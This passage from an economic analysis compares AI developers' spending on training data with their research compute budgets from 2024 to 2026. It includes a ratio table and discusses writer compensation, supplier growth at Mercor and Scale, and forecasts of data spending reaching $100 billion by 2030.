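Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about 3,400 tokens an hour. At that speed, typing the 18 trillion tokens in the 10^26 FLOP run would take 5.4 billion hours. Even at $5 an hour, the wages would come to $27 billion, about 170 times the $160 million cost of the run. This estimate excludes time for research and thought, so the labour behind the text was worth more.

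Kandpal and Raffel's claim is about what developers ought to pay for data. Developers have paid some large owners of text, but most writers have received nothing. Most of the text was free for both GPT-4 and Grok 4, so payments that were never made cannot explain why the developer's bill rose from $40 million for GPT-4 to $500 million for Grok 4.

Paying for data could explain a future rise in training costs. If courts or legislators made developers pay 1% of Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, text would cost between 0.1 and 10 times as much as the training run. Anthropic's settlement shows that a developer can face a large bill for text years after collecting it, although that case concerned pirated copies rather than the web pages that make up most training data. Kandpal and Raffel ask whether developers could afford to pay writers fairly, and note that such payments would make it even harder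 for smaller companies to compete.

### Which is larger, and which is growing faster

For 2026, DePue's $7 billion for data can be compared with research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose compute spending is best known. Their research compute comes to about $36 billion if research accounts for half of OpenAI's expected $50 billion in compute spending, as it did in 2025, and 60% of Anthropic's $18.8 billion for the first nine months. The 2025 row below uses The Verge's estimate for data and, for compute, adds OpenAI's expected training costs to Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic.

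| Period | Who pays | Data counted | Compute counted | Data per $1 of compute | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All customers (data); developers of leading models (compute) | Labelling companies' revenue | Final runs only | $3.10 | Weak, because the two sides do not match |
| 2024 | All customers (data); OpenAI (compute) | Surge and Scale, $2.1–2.6 billion | Research compute, $5 billion | $0.41–$0.52 | Fair, but leaves out smaller sellers and other buyers' compute |
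| January–September 2025 | MiniMax | At most $86 million | Research compute, $142 million | At most $0.61 | Good as an upper limit |
| January–June 2025 | Z.ai | At most $48 million | Research compute, $183 million | At most $0.26 | Good as an upper limit |
| 2025 | About five developers (data); OpenAI and Anthropic (compute) | All data spending, over $10 billion | Training and research, over $13 billion | About $0.76 | Weak; compute of other buyers would lower it |
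| 2026 | All customers (data); OpenAI and Anthropic (compute) | Outside suppliers, $7 billion | Research compute, about $36 billion | About $0.19 | Weak on data, fair on compute |
| 2016–2024 | Nobody | Unpaid labour of writers | Training of 64 models | $10–$1,000 | Hypothetical |

Spending on research compute exceeds spending on data in every row that includes both. The two are closest in 2025, when the data estimate is the least reliable and the compute figure leaves out at least three large buyers. If Google, Meta and xAI together spent as much on research compute as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the ratio would fall to about $0.38 of data spending per dollar of research compute.

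Growth is harder to judge, because the growth of one supplier, Mercor, exaggerates the growth of the data market. Mercor's sales in the first half of 2026 were 70% higher than in all of 2025, while Anthropic's compute bill for the same six months was 22% higher than in all of 2025. Some of Mercor's growth was business it took from Scale after Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale because they did not want a competitor to learn what data they were buying.

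DePue's figure of $7 billion for the whole data market in 2026 is about three times the combined revenue of Surge and Scale in 2024. The increase would be smaller if the 2024 total included smaller sellers. OpenAI's research compute grew about fivefold over the same period, if half of its 2026 budget goes to research. Compute has probably grown faster than data spending, but the opposite could be true if the 2026 data figure is too low by a few billion dollars.

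A data budget can grow quickly and still become a smaller part of total spending. At a billion dollars, Anthropic's environments budget would have been about a quarter of its research compute spending in 2025, but less than a tenth of the likely figure for the first nine months of 2026.

DePue expects data budgets to approach compute budgets, with the industry spending over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to almost double every year to grow from $7 billion to $100 billion by then. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training by the end of the decade, or about $100 billion a year from 2027. If both forecasts came true, the whole industry would spend about as much on data in 2030 as OpenAI alone spent on training in an average year.
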